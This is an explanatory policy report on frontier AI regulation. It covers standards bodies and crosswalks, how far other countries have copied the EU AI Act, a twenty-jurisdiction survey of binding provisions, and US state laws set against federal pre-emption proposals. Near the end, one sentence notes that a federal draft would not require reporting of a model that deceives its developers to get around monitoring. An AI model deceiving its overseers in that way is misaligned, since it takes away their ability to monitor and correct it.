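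Technical standards have a small role in frontier AI law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices into their safety frameworks, but the developers choose which ones.

Standards bodies and governments also publish tables, often called *crosswalks*, that match one framework to another. NIST has produced them with Singapore and Japan. BSI's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), the British edition of EN 18286, includes a mapping for companies that already use ISO/IEC 42001. A company can use such a table to find evidence it already has. But a row that matches "risk assessment" in one framework to "risk assessment" in another would have hidden the disagreement that held up JTC 21. The annex that matches a cited harmonised standard's clauses to the Act does have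 legal weight, because it helps to define how far the presumption of conformity extends.

### Why trade rules favour international standards

Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, members must base their technical regulations on relevant international standards. A regulation that follows such a standard for a purpose such as safety is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. Members may depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for their aims, and Roberts and Ziosi note that this broad exception leads to divergence in practice.

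The exception has limits. The EU once reserved the name "sardines" for a single European species, although an international food standard let related species carry the name with a qualifier. Peru complained, and the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the EU in 2002. The EU would have a better case on ISO/IEC 42001, because that standard defines risk in a way that doesn't serve the AI Act's purpose.

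However, this agreement covers goods, and a frontier model that customers reach over the internet looks more like a service. WTO rules cover standards for services in much less detail, so the pressure to follow international standards is probably stronger for AI inside a car or a medical device than for a chatbot.

Europe's standards bodies have a more direct reason to use international texts, since their agreements with ISO and IEC give priority to international work that meets European legal and market needs. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, 35 percent of CEN's standards in 2023 were direct adoptions from ISO, and 81 percent of CENELEC's came from IEC. More than a third of the drafts in JTC 21 closely resembled ISO and IEC standards. The people who write international standards can therefore shape much of what European standards contain.

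### Who sits on the committees

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other online sources and found 143 people who appeared to belong:

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

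Corporations and consultancies made up 55 percent. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees. The Commission, however, told the Ombudsman that in a questionnaire JTC 21 members launched in March 2025, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

Both counts are incomplete. The first depends on who advertises their membership, and the second on a questionnaire whose results are on a private platform. They may also classify people differently, since a self-employed consultant could be an "independent" in one and industry in the other. Membership is also a poor guide to who does the work. An official in one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the subject and at most five write the text.

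The national committees matter because they hold the votes. Industry had 30 of the 52 listed seats on the Dutch AI committee, and civil society had two of the 89 on the British one. A multinational can join the committee in every country where it has an office. One expert recalled a meeting where people from seven countries made much the same point, which looked like consensus until the expert learned that "they all have the same line manager". Trade unions, consumer groups and other organisations that receive EU money to take part have no vote, although small businesses' representatives lead the working group responsible for several of the main standards.

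The Ombudsman closed her inquiry on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration, partly because the Commission reviews the substance of each standard. However, she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open.

### How consensus shapes the text

In ISO, *consensus* doesn't require unanimity, only that no important group sustains its opposition on a substantial point. A draft international standard passes if two-thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. SC 42 has 45 participating members. If all of them vote, and nobody else does, 12 can block a draft. Abstentions don't count, so if 21 members abstain, 7 can block it.

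A single reluctant country therefore can't block a standard as it could a treaty, but a fairly small group can. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that members from poorer countries often abstain because they can't take part fully, which makes blocking easier for everyone else. Drafters can also avoid a dispute by turning a requirement into a recommendation. The expert who sat on both committees blamed industry lobbying for the many ISO and IEC standards written as recommendations. That is one person's account, but it is consistent with JTC 21's difficulty in reusing those standards, since only requirements help create a presumption of conformity.

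Reaching consensus is also slow. ISO standards take 18 to 36 months to develop, long enough for frontier developers to release several generations of models. Wider participation can slow the process further, because newcomers reopen points that others had nearly settled.

The companies with the most experience testing frontier models do not always take part in standards work. Interviewees described OpenAI as largely absent. A chatbot works without an international safety standard, whereas internet companies needed common protocols for their products to connect.

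### Good practice without a pass mark

Supporters argue that standards can spread good practice to places that laws can't reach. Although Britain has left the EU, its standards body, BSI, published EN 18286 eleven days after the standard's adoption, according to BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026). Certification lets customers demand better management from suppliers in countries with no AI law. A standard for how to manage risk also goes out of date more slowly than a list of tests for particular models.

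Companies have adopted few of these standards so far. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees called the use of ISO/IEC 42001 an exception. In some industries a dominant buyer can make its suppliers get certified, but customers for general-purpose models are spread across the economy, and few have that much power over a frontier developer.

Critics' more basic complaint is that the standards focus on process rather than results. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for years, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company could complete every prescribed step to find and reduce bias and still sell a biased system. JTC 21's chair conceded that a focus on process makes outcomes harder to enforce. Frontier developers mostly set their own risk limits, so one with a very loose limit could still pass an audit of its management system.

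It isn't obvious that a standards committee should set the limit, though. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, concluded that neither the Act nor its technical standards were likely to settle the political questions in the Act's essential requirements. If legislators don't define "acceptable", a committee in which industry is heavily represented has to define it or let each company do so. Roberts and Ziosi recommend that the traditional bodies confine themselves to management practices and well-understood problems, while government AI institutes and industry groups write the detailed tests. That would use each group's strengths, but it wouldn't settle who chooses the pass mark for those tests.

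### Agreeing how to measure first

A pass mark also needs a common way of measuring. Suppose a rule requires developers to hold back any model that succeeds at more than half of a set of hacking tasks. A model has a 30 percent chance of completing each task in one attempt. One laboratory allows a single attempt and records 30 percent. Another allows three, and if the attempts are independent it should record:

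1 − 0.7³ = 0.657, or about 66 percent

The same model passes in one laboratory and fails in the other, and both have measured correctly.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science works on this problem. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026) lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. The group began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It dropped "safety" from its name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

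The network has run joint tests to compare methods. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes an exercise that examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. A later exercise, described in the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). UK AISI's list of nine participants in the agent exercise does not include the United States.

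In July 2026 the network published its first best-practice document, which explains how to run an evaluation, track its results and debug it (NAAIMES, 2026). The document came out 20 months after the network was founded, about as long as a quick ISO standard takes, though the network also ran its joint tests in that time.

Governments that disagree about regulation can still cooperate on measurement, because agreeing on how to count successful attacks doesn't commit any of them to a limit. In the United States, for example, NIST (2026) said that its AI centre would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" and for rigorous measurement science. Shared methods would also make a later rule easier to write and to compare across borders, but they don't give anyone the authority to apply one. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, almost every body that evaluates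 models lacks the power to act on what it finds, and only the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers.

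## How far have other countries followed the EU AI Act?

Few countries have followed the EU in regulating frontier developers. Several countries have passed or drafted laws that resemble the AI Act, but these laws mostly borrow its rules for particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and leave out its duties on developers of general-purpose models. Two years before the Act became law, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) forecast what other governments would take from it.

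### What Siegmann and Anderljung expected

The two researchers worked from the European Commission's draft. They expected large American technology companies to sell some EU-compliant products elsewhere, especially systems that the draft classed as high-risk. They also expected other governments to adopt similar rules, for any of four reasons:

- A government might regard the EU law as a well-made blueprint for goals it already had.
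- The EU might promote its approach in international bodies.
- Companies that already followed EU rules in a country would find a similar local law cheap to obey.
- The EU might reward adoption, for instance through trade rules.

They thought countries that trade heavily with the EU were the most likely to adopt similar rules, and that China was more likely to do so than the United States. They saw a significant chance that the high-risk requirements would become the international gold standard. They also thought a Brussels effect was more likely than a Washington or Beijing one, partly because the United States seemed unlikely to pass anything stricter.

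This forecast is hard to score because Siegmann and Anderljung predicted only that adoption was likely "for parts of" the EU's rules, so one borrowed risk category would satisfy it. The Commission's draft also had no separate duties for general-purpose models, although they noted that legislators might add some. Other countries' treatment of high-risk uses is therefore a better test of the forecast than their treatment of frontier models.

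The evidence for the prediction about trade is mixed. Norway is incorporating the Act into its own law, according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington. But Norway belongs to the European Economic Area, which commits it to adopting most single-market rules, so its adoption of the Act is closer to harmonisation than to voluntary imitation. Switzerland also trades heavily with the EU but is outside the EEA, and it has chosen narrow amendments to existing laws instead. An expert reviewer told Schwab and colleagues that Switzerland relies on the Act's reach beyond the EU's borders. Close trade ties can therefore weaken the case for copying the Act, because companies that export to the EU must comply with it anyway.

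The United States had more influence than the EU on compute thresholds, since South Korea adopted the American figure. A company that uses one standard in every market has to meet the strictest rule, but a legislature can copy the more lenient one.

### Few close imitators

CEPA found that only Canada and Brazil were drafting frameworks similar to the Act, and that Peru had already passed one. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025. Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Singapore and Japan preferred guidance, existing laws or rules for particular sectors.

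CEPA gives several reasons why more countries have not copied the Act. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo considers it too complicated to copy, because it combines product-safety audits, tests for fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one statute. The EU also legislated before international efforts such as the Hiroshima process had settled on a shared approach. And companies bear much of the cost of complying before a product is on sale, when start-ups can least afford it, whereas Britain and Japan let companies release products and monitor them afterwards. CEPA suggests that a scandal could lead more countries to copy the Act, since governments under pressure to act would have a finished law to work from.

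*How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, from the American technology think tank ITIF, lists 21 countries that had adopted or proposed EU-style digital rules by August 2025. Most of those rules concern data protection or online platforms. In its discussion of AI, ITIF describes only three laws or bills modelled on the Act, in Brazil, Peru and Turkey. Such counts depend on how closely a rule must resemble the EU's to be included, so comparing the provisions is more useful.

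### Seven laws and bills

| Country | What resembles the EU Act | Main differences | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Compute threshold; extra duties for "high-impact" uses | Higher threshold plus two conditions; no outright bans; low fines | In force since January 2026 |
| Vietnam | Risk classes; conformity assessment for high-risk systems | Three classes; much detail left to decrees | In force since March 2026 |
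| Peru | Risk classes; transparency; human oversight | No assessment, testing or reporting duties for general-purpose models | Law passed in July 2023 |
| Japan | Very little | No fines; companies asked to cooperate | Passed in May 2025, in force |
| Brazil | Risk classes; assessment before release; incident reports | Reporting deadline left to sector regulators | Senate passed it in December 2024; still a bill in July 2026 |
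| Chile | Four risk classes; mandatory evaluation | Little sign of general-purpose model rules | Before Congress since 2024, with little prospect of passing |
| Kenya | Risk assessment by providers before release | Regulator would accredit AI auditors | Bill of February 2026, in committee in July |

South Korea comes closest to the EU on frontier models. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, only the EU and Korea impose duties based on a property of the model itself. Both set a compute threshold and let officials designate further systems. Korea's rules cover fewer systems because its decree sets a higher threshold and adds two extra conditions.

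Korea's act also names different dangers from the EU's Code of Practice. It requires companies to assess and manage risks, and refers to matters such as critical infrastructure, public health and financial stability, but Schwab and colleagues found no catastrophic risk named in it. The act also doesn't set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. The only reporting duty they found in Korea was in voluntary guidelines for financial companies. In mid-2026, however, the government was consulting on a notice for operators above the compute threshold, which might fill part of this gap.

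Korea's AI act omits most of the EU's pre-release enforcement. CEPA notes that the act requires no outside audit or extensive technical file, and that officials mostly intervene once a system is on the market. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about €21,000. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, which is €30 million for a company with a turnover of €1 billion. A frontier developer could treat the Korean fine as a minor expense, so the act's force depends more on officials' power to order corrections and companies' desire to stay on good terms with them.

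**Brazil's** bill 2338/2023 is closer to the EU act in overall structure. It divides dangerous systems into "excessive" and "high" risk, requires an assessment before a system goes on sale, and creates a national system of regulators that can impose penalties. Unlike Korea's act, it would make providers report serious incidents, though Article 42 leaves the deadline to sector regulators, which have not set one. CEPA reports that industry pressure has already weakened some of the high-risk provisions.

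While the bill is pending, other Brazilian authorities have made binding rules. The National Council of Justice, which governs the courts, requires them to report adverse events involving generative AI within 72 hours. The electoral court regulates the distribution of AI-generated campaign material. These rules apply to courts and campaigners but not to model developers, and they do not depend on the EU-style bill.

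Whether **Peru** has followed the AI Act depends on which part of the Act is compared. ITIF describes Peru's July 2023 law as closely aligned with the EU approach because it classifies systems by risk and requires transparency and human oversight. CEPA also counts Peru as an imitator, but cites analysts who warn that the country lacks the oversight to enforce its laws. Schwab and colleagues, however, found that Peru regulates general-purpose AI only through prohibitions in a criminal statute, with no rules on assessing risks, testing models or reporting incidents. The 2023 law also came almost a year before the EU adopted its Act, so Peru's legislators could only have drawn on a draft.

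**Vietnam** included AI provisions in a broader digital technology law in June 2025 and passed a separate AI law that December. The AI law sorts systems into high, medium and low risk and requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems, much as the EU Act does.

**Japan** took the opposite course. Its AI promotion act sets up a government headquarters under the prime minister, calls for a national plan and asks companies to cooperate, but it imposes no fines. Japan's more demanding rules are in government purchasing. A June 2026 guideline uses checklists to make suppliers of generative AI test their systems before release and again after a major model update. The guideline is hard to ignore only for companies that sell to the government.

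**Chile's** bill has the EU's four risk levels and would require both providers and deployers to carry out evaluations. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that the government's revised text was closely modelled on the AI Act, and that universities, businesses and civil society had all opposed it at public hearings. The government that took office in March 2026 has not supported the bill. Chile's consumer agency only recommended that companies be open about their use of AI, but chatbots on commercial websites now identify themselves.

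Kenya's bill would require providers to assess serious risks before release and would create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers. Like the EU AI Act, it would place duties on providers, but that similarity alone doesn't show that the drafters copied the Act. For now, Kenya has no binding rules on general-purpose AI, and the government has not yet set up the incident-reporting channel it promised in its national strategy.

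The AI Act contains one set of rules for high-risk uses and another for general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues found that every government in their sample except Korea had taken up only the rules for high-risk uses. This is understandable in a country where many companies use AI but none trains a frontier model. It also means that rules that look closely modelled on the AI Act may impose nothing new on the developer of the model.

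### Does copying the Act harm poorer countries?

ITIF calls the spread of EU digital rules "regulatory imperialism". It argues that governments adopt the rules because they fear losing access to the EU market, and that poorer countries then can't afford the regulators or the compliance costs. It also argues that Western companies gain an advantage because they already know how to comply. ITIF recommends that poorer countries write more flexible rules of their own and cooperate regionally.

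Most of ITIF's evidence comes from data protection, where governments have had longer to copy the EU. Kenya's data protection authority reported that it lacked 76 percent of the resources it needed. Cape Verde's authority approved more than 1,300 international data transfers in 2022 and fined nobody. In Brazil, 17 Western suppliers of privacy technology were competing with 4 domestic ones by 2021. The Kenyan and Cape Verdean figures are good reasons to doubt that a small regulator could enforce a complicated AI law.

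Other evidence is weaker. ITIF cites a study that attributes a 9.1 percent fall in South Africa's gross output to data restrictions between 2013 and 2018. But the GDPR only began to apply in May 2018, so it can't have caused the earlier restrictions.

The market-access argument also applies less well to AI. Under the GDPR, the European Commission can declare a country's data protection "adequate", which lets personal data flow there freely from the EU. This gives governments a strong reason to match EU law, although ITIF points out that India, Kenya, Brazil and South Africa had all adopted similar rules without receiving such a decision by August 2025. The AI Act offers no equivalent reward. A Kenyan company that sells a high-risk system in Europe must comply with the Act whatever Kenyan law requires. This may help explain why fewer countries have imitated the Act than the GDPR. ITIF says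 that India and South Africa have chosen not to follow the Act.

Scholars who write about the "Global Majority", meaning marginalised countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania, share some of ITIF's concerns but not its dislike of regulation. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, report criticism that European rules may not suit local norms, local economies or governments' capacity to enforce them. For example, the African Union's 2024 AI strategy lists electronic waste, data centres' demand for water and the erosion of indigenous knowledge among AI's risks. A government that only borrowed the EU's list of high-risk uses could miss these risks.

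Okolo and Raji propose that these countries help write international rules from the start, instead of signing texts that others have written. They accept some European ideas, and criticise a 2023 Nigerian bill partly because it requires risk assessment but, unlike the EU AI Act, doesn't sort systems into levels of risk.

ITIF also argues that lower-income countries naturally adopt less stringent rules than richer ones. This fits the laws in force better than the drafts. Schwab and colleagues found that, of the non-EU jurisdictions in their sample, only Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria had proposed laws that would require providers to assess risks, evaluate systems and report incidents. Japan and Singapore, which have more developed AI industries, rely on voluntary methods. But none of the four bills has passed, so it is not yet known whether these countries can enforce such rules.

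*Risk without borders*, an analysis by the Spanish think tank Real Instituto Elcano, takes a more sympathetic view of the AI Act than ITIF does, though it doesn't respond to ITIF directly. It examined how well the Act covers nine kinds of malicious use and found extensive coverage of only one, state surveillance and oppression. Four others, including fraud and cyberattacks, had partial coverage, and the remaining four, including biological and chemical weapons, had almost none.

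Elcano considers most of these gaps reasonable within Europe, because other laws fill them. Bioweapons, fraud and cyberattacks were already crimes, and separate EU laws cover online platforms and product cybersecurity. A country that copied only the AI Act would copy its gaps without those other laws. Elcano therefore wants the EU to strengthen the Act when it comes up for review, and to acknowledge in the meantime that the current version doesn't work well as a model for other countries.

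Elcano counts biological and chemical weapons, a risk particularly relevant to frontier models, as almost uncovered because the Act itself contains only general duties for models with systemic risk. The Code of Practice makes those duties specific and names such weapons. A foreign parliament that copied the Act into its own law would get neither the Code nor an AI Office with the staff to question developers.

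ITIF fears that countries will copy too much, while Elcano's analysis suggests that copying the AI Act alone would not be enough. For frontier safety, the worst outcome may be that countries copy only the rules on high-risk uses. Local companies, hospitals and banks would then pay to comply, while the foreign developer of the model they all use would have no new obligations.

### Twenty jurisdictions, provision by provision

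The study by Schwab and colleagues, which covers nineteen countries and the EU, provides the broadest evidence on what governments have adopted. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official texts for rules aimed at general-purpose AI. They included documents that defined general-purpose AI or a subclass of it, such as generative AI, or that addressed its specific risks. They found 101 instruments, including laws, guidance, national strategies and bills.

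The team then extracted every provision on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions or incident reporting. It made 587 records, of which 382 are provisions and 205 are confirmed absences. It recorded an absence only after doing a standard search and sending the results for that jurisdiction to an outside expert. Most surveys of AI law list only what exists, so their readers can't tell whether a country has no rule or nobody looked for one.

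Only 85 of the 382 provisions are in binding law:

| Jurisdiction | Binding provisions | Where they are |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 26 | Mainly the AI Act |
| Brazil | 18 | Criminal, judicial and electoral rules |
| United Kingdom | 12 | Online safety and criminal law |
| South Korea | 8 | AI Framework Act and its decree |
| Taiwan, Australia, Singapore, Peru, Canada, India and Dubai's financial centre | 21 in total | Mostly laws for particular sectors or subjects |

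Many of these provisions have little to do with frontier developers. None of Britain's twelve, for example, imposes a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. Britain's AI Security Institute has no statutory mandate and tests only the frontier models that companies choose to submit.

Schwab and colleagues also report that ten jurisdictions have no binding provision. Two of them, France and Germany, have none of their own but are subject to the AI Act. A third is evidently the United Arab Emirates, whose only binding provisions come from Dubai's financial free zone. No binding rule on general-purpose AI applies in the other seven (Japan, Israel, Switzerland, Kenya, Chile, Nigeria and South Africa), at least under the study's definitions.

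The provisions are often incomplete even where they exist:

- **Risk assessment.** Less than a quarter of the provisions require anyone to send the assessment to a named authority. Almost half place the duty on a public body rather than a company.
- **Evaluation.** Of 136 provisions, 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow for an independent assessor, with some overlap. Most name a kind of test without saying what result would count as a failure. Only two call for testing how much a model adds to what a person could already do.
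- **Prohibitions.** Ninety concern uses of AI, 24 concern capabilities and 13 concern harmful outcomes. None specifies a level of capability at which it takes effect. Authorities can test a capability before release, but they can usually enforce a ban on a use only after someone has broken it.
- **Incident reporting.** There are 27 provisions, and 19 of them state no penalty for failing to report. In this sample, only EU law currently binds a provider to report serious AI incidents.

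Schwab and colleagues suggest that governments have built on existing institutions. About four in five of the 144 public bodies in their data existed before they took on AI. A bank regulator can impose AI rules quickly because it already supervises the banks, but it has no such relationship with a developer abroad. A bank's existing reporting duties may also not cover an AI incident that causes no data breach, suspicious payment or interruption of service. The researchers present their explanation as a hypothesis, and that caution seems right because the texts show what governments did but not why.

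### Does South Korea require developers to test their models?

Schwab and colleagues contradict themselves on this point. Their abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but their detailed results list two such duties, in Article 55 of the EU AI Act and Article 30 of Korea's Framework Act.

The wording of Article 30 supports the abstract's account. Under it, the science ministry may support voluntary verification and certification, and companies should try to have high-impact AI certified beforehand. This is much weaker than the EU's requirement that providers of models with systemic risk carry out adversarial testing. CEPA also describes outside certification in Korea as optional.

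Korea's stronger duty is in Article 32, which requires companies with systems above the compute threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and to submit the results to the ministry. A developer could hardly do this well without testing, but the article doesn't prescribe a test. The claim that only the EU requires evaluation is therefore correct for explicit requirements, but it understates Korea's law, because a binding duty to assess risk will often lead to evaluation.

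Translation may have contributed to the confusion. Nobody on the team read Korean well enough to work without help, so they used AI translation, checked it by translating the text back, and consulted experts when the versions differed. A phrase that asks companies to make an effort can easily be mistaken for an obligation once it is recorded in a database.

### What the numbers can't measure

Because the study's criteria come partly from EU, OECD and G7 texts, a country that controlled AI in a way unfamiliar to those texts would score badly even if its method worked well. Schwab and colleagues tried to reduce this bias by defining systemic risk more broadly than the EU does and by including laws that define only generative AI. The main pattern remained when they left out the twelve instruments that qualified only through a definition of generative AI.

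The counts also measure how much governments have written rather than how strict the rules are. One section of a law normally counts as one record, whether it contains a minor formality or a heavy duty. The line between binding and non-binding rules isn't always clear either. The study's text treats the Brazilian courts' AI resolution as binding law, but its reference list labels the resolution soft law, and Brazil's total of 18 depends partly on which classification is used. The study also excludes defence and national security, where governments may have unpublished rules.

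A rule's legal status can also be a poor guide to how much pressure companies face to follow it. Japan has no binding provision in the data, but its companies reportedly obey ministry guidance anyway, because those that ignore it may lose out in bidding and procurement. A bank in the United Arab Emirates that disregards the central bank's AI guidance risks its licence, although the guidance is not formally binding. The 22 percent figure therefore understates the pressure on some companies. It could overstate the pressure elsewhere, because the researchers did not examine whether the binding laws are enforced.

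Informal pressure matters less for frontier developers than for banks or local suppliers, because it works on companies that need a licence, a contract or a good relationship with the ministry. A developer in California may want all of these in Japan, which is a large market, but care much less about them in a small one.

### Shared wording in national strategies

National AI strategies are much more alike than AI laws. Nearly all of the 74 strategies that Faveri and Bhasin studied support research and ethical AI, but fewer than 30 focus on legislation and regulation, and only 23 include human rights among their goals.

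Faveri and Bhasin coded each theme as present or absent, so a passing mention counts as much as a detailed plan. Their results are therefore evidence about the language countries use, and they cover only countries whose strategies were available in English.

The vocabulary that national AI strategies share is weak evidence of the AI Act's influence. Forty-nine countries had published strategies by the end of 2020, several months before the European Commission proposed the Act. Some of the shared vocabulary may also have come from regional bodies. African countries' strategies closely matched the African Union's priorities, more closely than EU members' strategies matched the EU's.

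## Would a US federal law be a floor or a ceiling for state laws?

The closest copying of frontier AI laws has been between American states. Most leading frontier developers are American and several are based in California, so a state legislature can reach companies that most national governments can't. A developer couldn't escape these laws by moving away. New York's, for example, covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state. In practice it applies to a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. Congress could replace the state laws with a national one, and the main bills proposed in 2026 would do so.

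### What each state copied and what it added

The three laws share a 10²⁶ threshold, a definition of catastrophic risk, a list of ten topics for safety frameworks and two tiers of duties. Any company that trains a frontier model must publish a transparency report with each new model, giving its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from models it uses in-house.

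| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation; large developers need an anonymous internal channel | No new protections | Closely follows California |
| Filing with the state | None | Ownership and contacts, renewed every two years | Ownership and contacts, renewed every year |
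| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

Governor Hochul signed the New York legislature's original, stricter bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment, introduced in January and signed in March, brought New York into line with California in what IAPP's *The new frontier* calls a "remarkably rapid example of the Sacramento Effect". The text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows that the amendment replaced the entire original article with a near-copy of California's law and postponed the start from 90 days after enactment to January 2027.

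Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) write in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* that Hochul probably pushed for California's text because it seemed less likely to provoke the industry. If so, New York learned from California which law could survive politically. New York also added a provision that could matter later, which lets its new office create further reporting and publication requirements by regulation, without going back to the legislature.

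The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* borrows from both California and New York. It takes its wording on frameworks from California instead of New York's slightly tighter version, and it copies California's anonymous channel for worried employees. Its 72-hour deadline for incident reports, filing requirement and rising fines match New York's.

Neither of the other two laws requires a comparable audit, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* points out. But an earlier version of SB 53 included annual audits by independent third parties, according to a summary by LegiPlex, a bill-tracking service. California's final text lacks this requirement, which Illinois seems to have revived.

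From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements on frameworks and transparency, where it deviated, and how good its internal controls are. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

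The audit mainly checks whether a company keeps its own promises, so a developer with very loose risk limits could still pass. But regulators in California and New York have no such independent audit to rely on. If a company falsely claims to have tested its safeguards, an auditor with access to internal records is much more likely to notice than a journalist who reads the published framework.

The fines are small for companies of this size. A $3 million penalty is 0.6 percent of revenue for the smallest company that the heavier duties cover, and a smaller share for larger companies. The EU's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is 3 percent of revenue.

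### When a state accepts a federal rule

All three laws let a developer meet some state duties by following a federal rule. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its standards for incident reporting are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that opts in follows the federal standard, and breaking it counts as a violation of California law. New York adopted this clause but also requires the developer to send the state a copy of each report.

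The clause in New York's and California's laws applies only to incident reports, so a developer would still have to publish its framework. Phillips-Robins and Singer describe New York's clause more broadly, as covering the state's transparency standard. Illinois extended the clause to its whole act, but the federal rule must also require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own.

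None of the three clauses accepts compliance with EU law or another state's law. Under all three, the state decides whether the federal rule is good enough. *Pre-emption*, the displacement of state law by federal law, takes that decision away from the state. California's legislature provided for this in SB 53, which AGORA reproduces. The act does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it.

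### Floors, ceilings and empty ceilings

*Floor pre-emption* sets a national minimum and lets states go further. For example, many states set a minimum wage above the federal one. Under *ceiling pre-emption*, states may not add to the federal rule. California and Illinois impose such ceilings on their own cities. California's SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since January 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

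Suppose a federal law gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident. If it were a floor, New York and Illinois could keep their 72-hour deadlines, and developers operating there would still have to meet them. If it were a ceiling, the 15-day deadline would replace the 72-hour ones. A federal deadline of 24 hours would tighten the rules in all three states even if it were a ceiling. How well a federal law protects people therefore depends on how strict it is, as well as on whether states may go further.

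Congress can also forbid state rules without setting federal ones, which leaves a ceiling with no floor. It considered doing so in 2025, when a budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 that July, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

### Four federal proposals

| Proposal | Duties for developers | Effect on the three state laws | Latest status |
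|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | None yet; a federal agency is to consider a disclosure standard | None by itself | White House followed with a policy framework for Congress in March 2026 |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Frameworks, transparency and incident reports, licensed audits | Three-year bar on state laws specifically about model development | Discussion draft; its sponsors drew the FRONTIER Act from it |
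| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July 2026 | Much the same, with details set by rule | Displaces them | Introduced, but not on the House floor by 17 September |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Testing, publication, outside evaluation, security | Displaces them and stops states from suspending models | Not introduced; Anthropic has promised to revise it |

The executive order has had the least legal effect. It directs the Federal Communications Commission to consider a reporting and disclosure standard intended to override state law. Phillips-Robins and Singer doubt that the commission has the authority to do this, and they expect the administration to achieve little without Congress. Non-binding federal guidance wouldn't override state law, although states could choose to accept it under their equivalence clauses.

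The order's effect on frontier laws is also uncertain because the administration's targets have shifted. A leaked draft named SB 53 as an example of a burdensome law, but the published order doesn't mention it. Phillips-Robins and Singer concluded in February that SB 53 and the RAISE Act were no longer the main targets. Two months later, *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) still listed the RAISE Act among the "woke" state laws that the White House cited in defence of its framework.

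**The Great American AI Act** is a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. Its provisions on frontier models closely follow the state laws, including the 10²⁶ threshold, so the ideas that New York and Illinois took from California have now reached Congress. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the draft would put the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in charge of the scheme and give it $100 million a year.

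The draft would be stricter than state law in some places and weaker in others. It has California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, and as a ceiling it would override the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois. It also would not require developers to report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring. It would be stricter in covering incidents that haven't caused harm, so a developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights before anyone used them to hurt people.

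Its audits would also go further than Illinois's. Large developers would need an audit within a year of enactment and every six months after that. Federally licensed auditors would assess both whether a developer has complied and whether its safeguards are adequate. The government could order an extra audit after a serious incident.

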